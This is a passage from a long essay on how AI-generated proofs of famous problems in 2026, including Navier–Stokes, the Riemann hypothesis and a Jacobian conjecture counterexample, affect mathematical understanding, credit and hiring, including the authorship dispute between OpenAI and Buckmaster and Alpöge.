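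Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that mathematicians would supply the theories and ideas while AI handled some of the technical details. As AI improved, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Jordan Ellenberg similarly predicted in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong* that mathematicians would keep relabeling as "computation" whatever machines learned to do. Computers had already taken over many calculations that once counted as research.

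This has worked for a long time, but only because people could always move on to something that machines couldn't do. Jacob Tsimerman, who was about to join OpenAI's safety team, thought they would soon be unable to. He recalled people saying that AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would do contest problems but never research. Now he was hearing that it would never build theories.

The interviews took place before OpenAI's non-sofic group and the events that followed. According to the article, the basic structure of the field would survive if AI stopped improving. By October Etingof and Gerovitch, who found the growth of knowledge "extremely exciting", thought that this structure already could not survive. The interviews are good evidence that mathematicians like AI when they control the project, but they don't show how the same people felt in November.

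### Baker and Barak on adapting

Baker, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, wrote his post just after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He uses AI to prove and formalise theorems, write software, proofread exams and summarise new research. Most importantly, he uses it to understand ideas that interest him, which he considers the point of research. He says he would be thrilled if he could freeze the moment.

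But he is also angry and grieving. He thinks OpenAI may have acted unethically in overtaking a rival team, and he resents news coverage that left out people whose ideas the proof relied on. The news that somebody had solved a famous problem felt like a loss to him, when it should have felt like a triumph. He quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who says she wouldn't buy her favourite band's new album if AI had written the songs.

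Baker argues that mathematicians should adapt to AI whether or not they like it. He suspects that they might all reject the trade if they could vote on it, but they won't get a vote. He compares asking whether AI is good or bad to asking the same about nuclear weapons, which exist and which people have to manage. The weakness of this argument from inevitability is that, although AI won't disappear, how companies test and release it is still undecided. His own comparison supports this objection, because governments did negotiate limits on nuclear weapons.

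He is more persuasive about what mathematicians will do next. Some will manage AI systems, much as scientists run laboratories, and others will interpret the results, which makes mathematics more like one of the humanities. His notebooks contain dozens of problems that public models couldn't solve in September, and he says he can always invent harder ones. He adds that a theorem of Gödel's means there will always be problems that even the best AI can't solve. This is true in a sense, but the theorem gives people no advantage over machines, so it can't guarantee mathematicians a role.

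Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2024, draws a similar conclusion from history. In *Math after AI* he notes that the present system, in which states pay researchers and researchers prize theorems, is fairly recent. Galileo had the Medici for patrons, Fermat practised law, and Newton worked at the Royal Mint. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their formulas secret. Euclid is famous mainly for organising what others had found. Barak thinks the ways of paying for and valuing mathematics can change again, as long as the community survives.

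He doesn't think mathematicians who care about applications can refuse discoveries made with AI. He also notes that Weinreich's proposal to give AI-free papers more weight doesn't say whether such papers may cite results that others proved with AI. This has mattered a great deal to number theorists since November, because forbidding such citations would stop them from citing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while allowing them would let AI into nearly everything they wrote.

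Barak expects people to keep up with AI through abstraction, which already lets undergraduates learn quantum mechanics even though human brains are the same as they were when people lived in caves. People might not follow every step of a proof, just as nobody checks a computer's multiplication. History partly supports this, but people built the earlier abstractions over generations, while Barak is relying on AI to build the next ones in a form that people can learn.

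### Ken Ono at Berkeley

On 10 September, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the number theorist Ken Ono spoke to students about what adapting might mean for them. He had spent about 30 years as what he called a "prototypical math researcher" and had advised 35 doctoral students, according to Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it*. He was on leave from the University of Virginia to work for Axiom Math, an AI start-up.

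Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the talk, which drew about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist," Ono said, or one very different from what they expected. "You need to brace." The audience was angry and frustrated, and he couldn't finish a slide without a new wave of questions. One student wasn't sure what to take away from it. *Openai Math jolts Berkeley as Ken Ono warns students* (Cole, 2026) reports that the session ran more than two hours past its allotted 50 minutes, and many students stayed afterwards to vent and console one another.

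Ono's job gives him an interest in people believing that AI will transform mathematics, but his forecast was not extreme. Tsimerman had said much the same in July, and the autumn's results made it more plausible. The student's question was still fair, because being warned to brace doesn't help anyone decide what to study. Mathematicians with secure posts can also welcome AI more easily. Baker says AI is a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career", and he thinks that students and researchers without permanent jobs are understandably frightened. If the public gains from faster progress, as Juhász argues, it is reasonable to ask the public to help the people who lose out from it, but those who put progress first have said little about how to do this.

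### Would taxpayers rather have the mathematicians?

The hardest objection for this group to answer is Tasmin's, that taxpayers gain more from a large community of mathematicians than from extra theorems. Models may produce theorems more cheaply, but she expects the public to lose teaching and training if models replace mathematicians. Baker accepts much of this and says it is "no secret" that most universities employ so many mathematicians because so many undergraduates take their courses.

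If the public pays for discoveries and machines make them more cheaply, a government could use Juhász's argument to cut mathematics departments. Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, pointed Understanding AI to a recent White House report with similar reasoning. It argues for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and uses AI in mathematics as a case study.

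Extra theorems probably also bring the public little benefit if nobody understands them. In the satire *Why are we even doing all this?*, the theoretical physicist Gambhir (2026) congratulates OpenAI on fulfilling every mathematician's childhood dream with its October release, namely that a corporate robot will one day compile "700 highly obscure barely-readable facts" to promote a share sale.

The best answer is that taxpayers can have both, because mathematicians can keep teaching no matter who proves the theorems. Governments should then pay for the teaching directly, so that nobody has to leave a problem unsolved to justify mathematicians' salaries. Juhász likewise says that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, not the unsolved problems.

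Barak adds a reason to keep people in research as well as in teaching. In 1940 the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, or was likely to for many years. Both now have military uses, through cryptography and satellite navigation. Barak argues that because such uses take so long to appear, a government that replaced its mathematicians with machines would not know for decades whether it had lost anything.

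This answer depends on people still wanting to become mathematicians. Tasmin thinks many won't if machines prove the new theorems, and then paying for teachers would not be enough to find good ones. But even if she is right, keeping AI away from famous problems would do little to help. Few students expected to solve one. They hoped to prove the smaller theorems that make up a thesis, and models available by monthly subscription can now prove many of those.

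## Does human understanding survive when machines find the proofs?

The dissenters and the people who put progress first disagree about what will happen to students, largely because they disagree about how people come to understand mathematics. The dissenters think people understand it only by making it. Most reformers, and most mathematicians who welcome AI, think people can understand it by working through what machines make.

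The version of the dissenters' claim worth debating is that a field's members go on understanding it only while many of them are finding new proofs, because that work is why they read each other's papers closely. Taken literally, the claim is false, since every mathematician understands calculus and no living one invented it. The serious version of the claim about digestion is that people can take any machine proof that matters and, with a manageable amount of work, extract ideas that they can explain to each other and use on other problems. The claim is trivial if it means only that people can learn something from a machine's proof.

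In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a program can check without understanding anything, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and reuse. Before AI, proofs tended to satisfy both.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) records that on 20 November, the day Alpöge released his Lean proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft. Mathematicians could trust Alpöge's proof although they could not follow it, whereas they could read Masullo's but had reason to doubt it.

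### Taking the Jacobian counterexample apart

The Jacobian counterexample fits in three lines, which makes it a good case to follow in detail. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question that he and Claude Fable answered. The counterexample is a map that takes three numbers and returns three:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

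Checking it takes two steps. The first is a routine calculation showing that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. The second is to evaluate the map at $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$. At the first point, every term except the lone $z$ is zero, so the output is $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. At the second, $1+xy$ is $-\tfrac12$, so the top line gives $-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$, and the other two lines give 0. The third point gives the same output, so the map sends three different points to one and has no inverse.

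Someone who has done this check knows that the conjecture fails but not why. Tao set out to explain why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which he posted on his blog the next day. Around 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, and a map of this size has only a few hundred coefficients to adjust, so the example looks like an extraordinary coincidence. Others had already found a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote with as little algebraic geometry and as few unexplained coincidences as he could.

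The conjecture is, in effect, that a polynomial map that is reversible near every point must be reversible overall. Squaring non-zero complex numbers is reversible near every point but not overall. If the result is 4, you can't tell whether you started from 2 or −2, but you can if you know that you started near 2. This isn't a counterexample, because it works only when zero is left out, and the difficulty is to find a polynomial map that behaves this way on a whole space.

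Tao gets it by multiplying polynomials. He maps each pair of a linear polynomial, $L=as+bt$, and a quadratic one, $Q=cs^2+dst+et^2$, to the cubic $LQ$. For example, the cubic $s^3-st^2$ factors as $s(s-t)(s+t)$. $L$ could be any of those three factors, with $Q$ the product of the other two, so the map sends three different pairs to the same cubic.

Doubling $L$ and halving $Q$ also leaves the product unchanged. To remove this ambiguity, Tao requires a quantity called the resultant, $a^2e-abd+b^2c$, to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when $L$ and $Q$ share a root, so this condition also prevents them from sharing one. If you change a known pair slightly, you can therefore still tell which root of the cubic came from $L$, so the map is reversible near that pair even though it is three-to-one overall.

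The remaining step is to work out the shape of the space of pairs. A pair has five coefficients subject to one condition, so the space has four dimensions, but it is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao reduces it to three dimensions by also setting the coefficient of $s^2t$ in the product to 1, so that $ad+bc=1$. If $a$ is not zero, the two equations determine $d$ and $e$ from the other three coefficients. If $a$ is zero, the equations become $b^2c=1$ and $bc=1$, which force $b=c=1$ and leave $d$ and $e$ free. He then shows that the two cases join smoothly, so that three coordinates, which can take any values, describe the whole reduced space. In those coordinates, the multiplication map is the original counterexample, up to trivial changes.

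After this, a mathematician can remember the idea in one sentence: multiply a line by a quadratic and forget which factor was which. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes academic credit for a "motivated explanation", and Tao's post is a good candidate. Tao also identifies the limits of the explanation. The cut works for only one of three possible types, and he writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

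Weinreich thinks Tao's use of a chatbot spoils the exercise. But Tao chose the language of analysis because he is more comfortable with it, and he could point to the step that still bothered him. Both suggest that he was rebuilding the argument rather than relaying it. Others have taken different approaches and got less far. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which products of $x$, $y$ and $z$ appear in the map but leaves their coefficients as an open problem.

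### Proofs that people could work with

A new theorem is stronger evidence of human understanding than an explanation, and the unit distance disproof led to one. The model's argument did not specify how far the exponent rises above 1. To get 0.014, Sawin had to go through the estimates and track how much each one lost, which is hard to do without following the proof. The theorem is small, but Sawin found it by working through a machine's argument. In Li and Litt's *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (2026), an interview from September, Litt counts the result among the genuinely impressive ones.

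Mathematicians have still been able to understand poorly written AI proofs, though more slowly. Quanta Magazine describes a nearly 100-page paper that Alpöge wrote with Claude, which the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a note that simplified and clarified the argument. In August, when an unreleased Claude raised the proven share of zeta zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, two mathematicians at Anthropic studied its paper and restated the proof concisely for experts. In both cases, one or two specialists rewrote the proof, and they had something like a normal paper to start from.

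Navier–Stokes is harder to call a success. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that an AI solution could appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He pointed out that the answer would hardly change weather forecasting or other applied work. If so, most of the value had to come from what people would learn while working towards a solution.

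OpenAI released a manuscript along with its Lean proof, but a reader who understands the manuscript may not understand the proof that Lean checked. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one.

Mathematicians kept working on fluid equations after OpenAI's result. By 20 November, Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof, with heavy AI help, that the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid can break down with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster also had a rougher proof for Navier–Stokes, again without the outside force that OpenAI's result needed. But Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Navier–Stokes argument follows a path people already expected to work,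 which is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that a true one lies close to it. The new proofs are some comfort to anyone who feared that the subject would die, but they don't show that anyone learned something from OpenAI's proof.

### Seventeen million lines

Tao ranked these results by how far people had digested them and put the Riemann hypothesis last. Alpöge had released a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files, but said it would be inappropriate to post a written version, which he called an "unreadable travesty" of more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real length was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bet that most of it was unnecessary. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that week that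 "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

People have since worked out the outline of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the Lean code, divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from that estimate.

1. The hard estimate puts a ceiling on a certain running sum over the primes. The ceiling grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{x}$, and it holds at every point on stretches from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, with $Y$ as large as you like.
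2. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the sum through that ceiling somewhere on such a stretch, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

A number theorist can follow steps 2 and 3 without much trouble. Step 1 depends on a chain of about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts, which carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. When $x$ is a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts.

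Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished a 164-page guide within a day and a 265-page version the day after. Rubinstein (2026) says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis from the hard estimate, then reduces the estimate to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, but it doesn't prove any of them outright.

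On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. A week later Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that needs only an average of a prime sum, taken at the fourth powers $j^4$. Holtz stresses in the abstract that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound.

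After twelve days, people could explain why the hypothesis follows from the estimate, but not why the estimate is true. Rubinstein's guide and Holtz's paper both stop there. Sernau's proof includes the estimate, but only as code, and the readable edition is longer than the 200,000-line sphere-packing proof that Mathlib's maintainers could not use. Still, the proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, and twelve days is very little time. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Many mathematicians are interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne explain it.

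In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further than they did in September and argue that a proof must be shareable and give people insight, so the Riemann result does not count as one. They are right that it lacks these qualities, but calling it empty hides that the hypothesis is true and that this certainty matters a great deal to anyone whose theorem assumed it. Their September essay called a Lean formalisation "a genuine and important contribution", which seems a better description.

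### The Library of Babel

In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a library holds every possible book of 410 pages. Every truth is somewhere on its shelves, but the librarians can't find it among the nonsense. Daniel Litt uses this image to describe his fear that AI could fill mathematics with correct statements that mean nothing to anyone. Checking proofs in Lean wouldn't prevent this, because it would remove only the false statements.

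In an essay that The Algorithmic Bridge quotes, Kirwin Hampshire changes the image by asking what would happen if some mechanism sorted the masterpieces from the random strings, and publishers could collect the masterpieces as they fell. This is closer to what OpenAI did in October, since its results answer questions that mathematicians had asked, and an answer has some meaning when people care about the question. Litt's version better describes what is inside the proofs. Sernau's team proved the same theorems with less than half a percent of the original lines, so most of what Lean had checked in November was true but useless.

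Collas argues that a correct answer is not enough, because a theorem passes on a capacity to think that each reader has to rebuild and cannot copy. He describes research as a loop in which people produce results and then take them up again, and taking them up renews the shared understanding. The danger is that machines produce results that nobody takes up. He complains that OpenAI's manuscript for its ten August results named no person a reader could write to. The Riemann proof had a human author to ask, which Tao counted as an advantage.

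Collas reports that AI companies ran into the same problem. Training on published papers and online forums worked less well than they had hoped, according to practitioners, so they paid mathematicians to write new training material. He also concedes that machines may one day choose good definitions, but somebody would still have to recognise them as good.

If Collas is right that every reader has to rebuild the understanding, the two claims at the start are closer than they sound. Tao did a good deal of mathematics when he digested the counterexample, while a student who reads a chatbot's summary of his post does none. Digestion would then work to the extent that people do some of it themselves, so it is unlikely to be quick.

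### Chess, photography and calculators

Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers the comparison to Move 37, a surprising move AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go is the more useful comparison for understanding, because professionals learned from Go programs that gave no reasons for their moves. They studied the moves, tried them out and changed how they open a game.

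But a Go player can test a new move in an evening, whereas a number theorist can't try out a chain of a thousand theta lifts. De Toffoli and Duede also object to comparing mathematics with games. They accept the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's point that the purpose of a game is in the playing and not only in winning, which is why chess survived. They see no need for mathematicians to rely on that argument, though, because mathematics also produces concepts and theories that people use for other things.

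Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares the proof to Deep Blue's brute-force search, though he warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated his analysis. The comparison also leaves out Alpöge, who guided Claude for months, according to Torres's summary of Quanta's account, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

When photography took over much of the work of portrait painters, they turned to things a camera could not do. This shows that an art can outlive its main paid task, and people cite it as a reason for optimism. But it is a poor guide to proofs, because a photograph, unlike a proof, can be understood by anyone who looks at it. Botanical illustration, which also survived the camera, is a closer parallel. A photograph shows one plant, while an illustrator has to decide which features belong to the species, and learns the plant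 by deciding. This supports the dissenters' case, or at least the case for digesting proofs by hand.

People who like AI most often compare it to calculators. Engineers stopped doing long division and still understood bridges, because they knew what division was and could have done it slowly on paper. The computer part of the four-colour proof is similar, and so, up to a point, is Holtz's use of the Riemann estimate, which she takes as given to show what follows. But nobody could have worked out the estimate on paper, and it contains the idea people most want. Calculator users already know the method they are handing over, whereas here the method is the unknown. The Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh expects mechanical reasoning to change what mathematics is as well as how people do it, whereas calculators never changed what engineering is.

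### What would settle it

If people can use the idea inside an AI proof, and not just its statement, to prove something different, they have understood it in the sense that matters to researchers. Sawin's exponent barely passes this test. The Riemann proof would pass if somebody used chains of theta lifts on another problem. The theorems that became unconditional in November don't count, because they needed only the result, not the proof.

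This test is already getting harder to apply, because when a new theorem comes from a person working with a model, an outsider can't tell whose understanding produced it. A cleaner test would give specialists who have studied a digestion several variations on the theorem and ask them to predict which are true before anyone runs a model. Somebody who has absorbed Tao's account should be able to make a good guess about what happens with polynomials of higher degree, unlike somebody who has only checked the determinant. This experiment would need few resources, but nobody seems to have tried it.

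Neither test addresses the dissenters' real worry, which is about people who train mainly by digesting proofs. Tao, Sawin, Engel, Rubinstein and Holtz all learned mathematics by proving things, long before a model could do it for them. Their successes show that people with this training can digest machine-made proofs, at least those of manageable size. These cases also cannot test Tasmin's further prediction that fewer people will want to learn the subject at all.

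To decide between the two claims, we would need to see whether mathematicians who proved little themselves as students can take apart a new machine proof, say which step they can't explain, and use its idea elsewhere. If they can, the dissenters are wrong about understanding, though they may be right about other things. If they can only pass on what a model tells them, then mathematicians' success in digesting machine proofs in 2026 depended on an older kind of training. Most doctorates take four to six years, so students who start now will not provide an answer before about 2030.

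## Credit, priority and hiring

People who spend years analysing machine proofs need jobs, but universities still hire mainly on who proves things first. A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 showed how little being nearly first now helps. Two mathematicians had spent about a year trying to show that fluid equations can break down. OpenAI heard a rumour about their work, put some 10,000 AI agents on the problem and overtook them in under four days.

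### The race for Navier–Stokes

The two were Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They collaborated privately, without formal backing from either employer, and used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They built on a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years showing that fluid equations can break down when an outside force is applied.

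Tao (2026) explains the strategy in general terms in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The equation of motion has the form $N(u)=f$, where $u$ is the flow and $f$ is the force.

1. Start with a smooth flow $u_{lo}$ and the force $f_{lo}$ that it requires.
2. Add a rapidly oscillating correction $u_{hi}$, chosen so that $N(u_{lo}+u_{hi})-N(u_{lo})\approx 0$. The flow changes a good deal, but the force hardly changes.
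3. Repeat this with finer and finer oscillations, each starting closer to the moment of breakdown.

In the limit, the flow breaks down while the force stays smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant that also worked for the Euler equations, and Tao thought the variant would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes.

The dates below come from OpenAI and from The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), and neither side seems to dispute them.

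- **15 August:** Buckmaster and Alpöge got their Euler result. Lean confirmed it a week later, and they began rewriting a machine-generated proof that they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics".
- **1 September:** OpenAI heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and set agents running a new, unreleased model on all the open ones.
- **3 September:** Buckmaster, who had heard that news of the pair's progress had reached OpenAI, wrote to a mathematician there. The reply asked for details and offered computing power.
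- **5 September:** OpenAI's agents finished a proof that Navier–Stokes can break down under a smooth force.
- **6 September:** OpenAI finished checking the proof in Lean, and its researchers spoke to Buckmaster.
- **7 September:** The pair released their results in an unpolished state, and Buckmaster published a statement about the calls.
- **8 September:** OpenAI announced its proof.

OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. The official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, the smoothness can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and showed that their solutions can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other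 problems to Navier–Stokes and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group proved C and D. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

### Two accounts of the calls

Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that its model had simply been given the problem statement. As the calls went on, he learned that a team had been at work, had tried easier problems first and had used an enormous amount of computing. This matches what OpenAI published two days later. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, had texted Alpöge that the proof came "with very little human input", and later said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. "Very little" is a poor description of the human input, because people chose the problems,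 moved the agents and decided which ideas to share, though Bubeck may well be right that the model did the mathematics.

The worst disagreement was about authorship. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's removal as an author. According to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. Bubeck's denial covers Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler paper, while Buckmaster appears to mean a possible paper on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI had suggested that Buckmaster become lead author of a rewritten version of that proof. Bubeck acknowledges saying this would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work, and he says Buckmaster and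 Alpöge had admitted using internal Anthropic models.

If Buckmaster had accepted the offer, he would have become the lead author of a theorem he had not proved and whose proof he had not seen. Bubeck had been even more generous in his first text, writing, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." The offer may have been well meant, but it treated authorship as something a company could give away.

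During the calls, Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed, and by his account Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he was facing slander and threats to go to the press. He apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words" and says he withdrew the remark immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his team had acted with integrity and generosity. No independent inquiry has examined the calls.

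OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. Buckmaster found the choice of a forced solution suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck denied any influence, but that OpenAI's method resembles the pair's. The resemblance is weak evidence of a leak, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, the agents could search a stored copy of the internet, and statements C and D explicitly allow a force. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) traces OpenAI's strategy to work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, which OpenAI's paper cites.

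### What has come out since

OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. By 12 September, The Pioneer reported, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the pair's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the rest of the pair's year of work. OpenAI has not published the materials behind the investigation or the full logs of its agents, so outsiders cannot verify the finding.

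On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their 79-page proof for Navier–Stokes without an outside force. Buckmaster said the text was unpolished because the pair couldn't risk waiting "after last time" (Shaw, 2026, *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*). Tao noted that the proof came with a Lean formalisation. But Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, wrote the next day that the pair had yet to release the numerical calculation the argument depends on.

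The November result also differs from OpenAI's in how fast the solution grows. In a Type I breakdown, the top speed grows no faster than $(T-t)^{-1/2}$ as the time $t$ approaches the breakdown time $T$. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, rebuilt OpenAI's solution and found growth like $(T-t)^{-(1+\delta)/2}$ with $\delta$ between 0 and $\tfrac{1}{200}$, which is just past that limit. They describe the pair's solution as Type I. So the pair did not simply remove the force from OpenAI's proof, although this does not show what OpenAI's model learned from the pair.

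The quarrel has reached the mathematical literature. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) lists Buckmaster's statement of 7 September in its bibliography.

### What a rumour can cost

The rumour was wrong because the pair had solved a version of the Euler problem, not a Millennium problem. But even a false report that someone has solved a problem can persuade others that an attempt may be worth the money. Altman said OpenAI was curious whether its model could do it too.

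OpenAI might have tried the Millennium problems anyway, since it also wanted to test a much stronger model, but it probably tried them when it did because of the rumour. A month later the company released hundreds of results on other open problems, so secrecy would not have protected work on a famous problem for long. Secrecy is much more useful to someone who has noticed a new question, or a connection that isn't on any list of open problems.

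In his essay in Proofs and Prompts, Juhász points out that mathematicians were scooping each other long before AI. He always thinks twice before discussing an unfinished project, because some people deliberately steal ideas and others forget a conversation and later "rediscover" what they heard. He wants to separate complaints about competition from complaints about attribution and broken confidences. OpenAI was entitled to try a famous open problem, and by Juhász's distinction the fair questions are whom it credited and what it did with private information.

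The custom of open competition works well between rivals of roughly equal strength. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem mostly in secret for seven years, but the rivals he feared would also have needed months or years. Buckmaster and Alpöge already had a verified Euler proof and were still making it readable when OpenAI passed them. The custom gives little protection to people who take time to write well if their competitor can spend millions of dollars in a week.

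A separate worry is that a company could benefit from drafts typed into its model if its staff read them, its agents looked them up, or it trained a later model on them. OpenAI denies the first two, and its two-month investigation bears on the third. Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. A professor whose university buys enterprise access may therefore have better protection than a student who pays for a personal subscription and never changes the settings. TNW notes that nobody has said publicly which plans Buckmaster and Alpöge used.

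In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) calls for firm guarantees that companies will not train on unpublished work without consent. He wants universities and funders to create shared AI tools that offer those guarantees. This would help, but it would not have stopped the rumour, the only leak that both sides confirm.

### Tao's two warnings

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao warned that mathematicians were using up a nonrenewable supply of good open problems. He compared problems that anyone can invent, such as finding a very distant digit of π, to the seawater around a country that has run out of drinking water. A good problem is just beyond what current techniques can do, and people learn something by trying to solve it.

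The Erdős problems show how quickly the supply of open problems can shrink. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects them, changed 111 from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), though people had solved some of those years earlier. That is five or six a month. OpenAI released more than three times as many results on a single day in October 2026. The problems are not all comparable, and the same article quotes the hope that clearing the easier ones will leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

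Navier–Stokes also still has open problems. Klainerman thinks OpenAI's solution is so contrived that it reveals little about real fluids. He considers the fundamental question to be whether fluids stay smooth for all time from all but some exceptional set of starting conditions, and he says it is far beyond both people and AI. Lei and Ren, at Fudan University, have learned enough from OpenAI's proof to simplify it and to name two ideas in it that they reused. Mathematicians usually find new problems by working on old ones like this. Tao's first warning is therefore most convincing for results that nobody goes on to study, and October's release must contain many of those.

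Tao's second warning was about secrecy. He argued that finding a promising problem has become the scarce skill, and that even a rumour that someone has found one can set off a huge AI effort to solve it. Mathematicians may then stop sharing good directions, which would reverse "centuries of traditions of open science". He also complained that companies did not disclose their failures, so nobody could tell which problems AI still could not solve. OpenAI has since reported a failure rate for its October attempts, but mathematicians would also need to know which problems it failed to solve.

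The evidence for this second warning is mostly anecdotes, such as Litt's colleagues keeping quiet about unfinished work and the pair rushing in November. But the incentive is clear, and people can act on it unnoticed.

Auffinger, who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, computer scientists and physicists, suggests in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians learn from neighbouring fields. Biologists have dealt with the fear of being scooped in at least two ways. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, genome researchers agreed that laboratories would release sequence data early and that others would let them publish the first full analysis. In 2018 the journal *PLOS Biology* said that it would still consider a paper if a competitor had published the same finding up to six months before. Mathematics journals could adopt the *PLOS Biology* rule immediately.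 The Fort Lauderdale agreement relies on everyone in a small field knowing and respecting each other, and AI companies have not yet shown that they belong to such a group.

### Who is the author?

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), signed "A worried Belgian researcher", objects that readers can't tell from this where the strategy came from, what the staff contributed and what the agents did.

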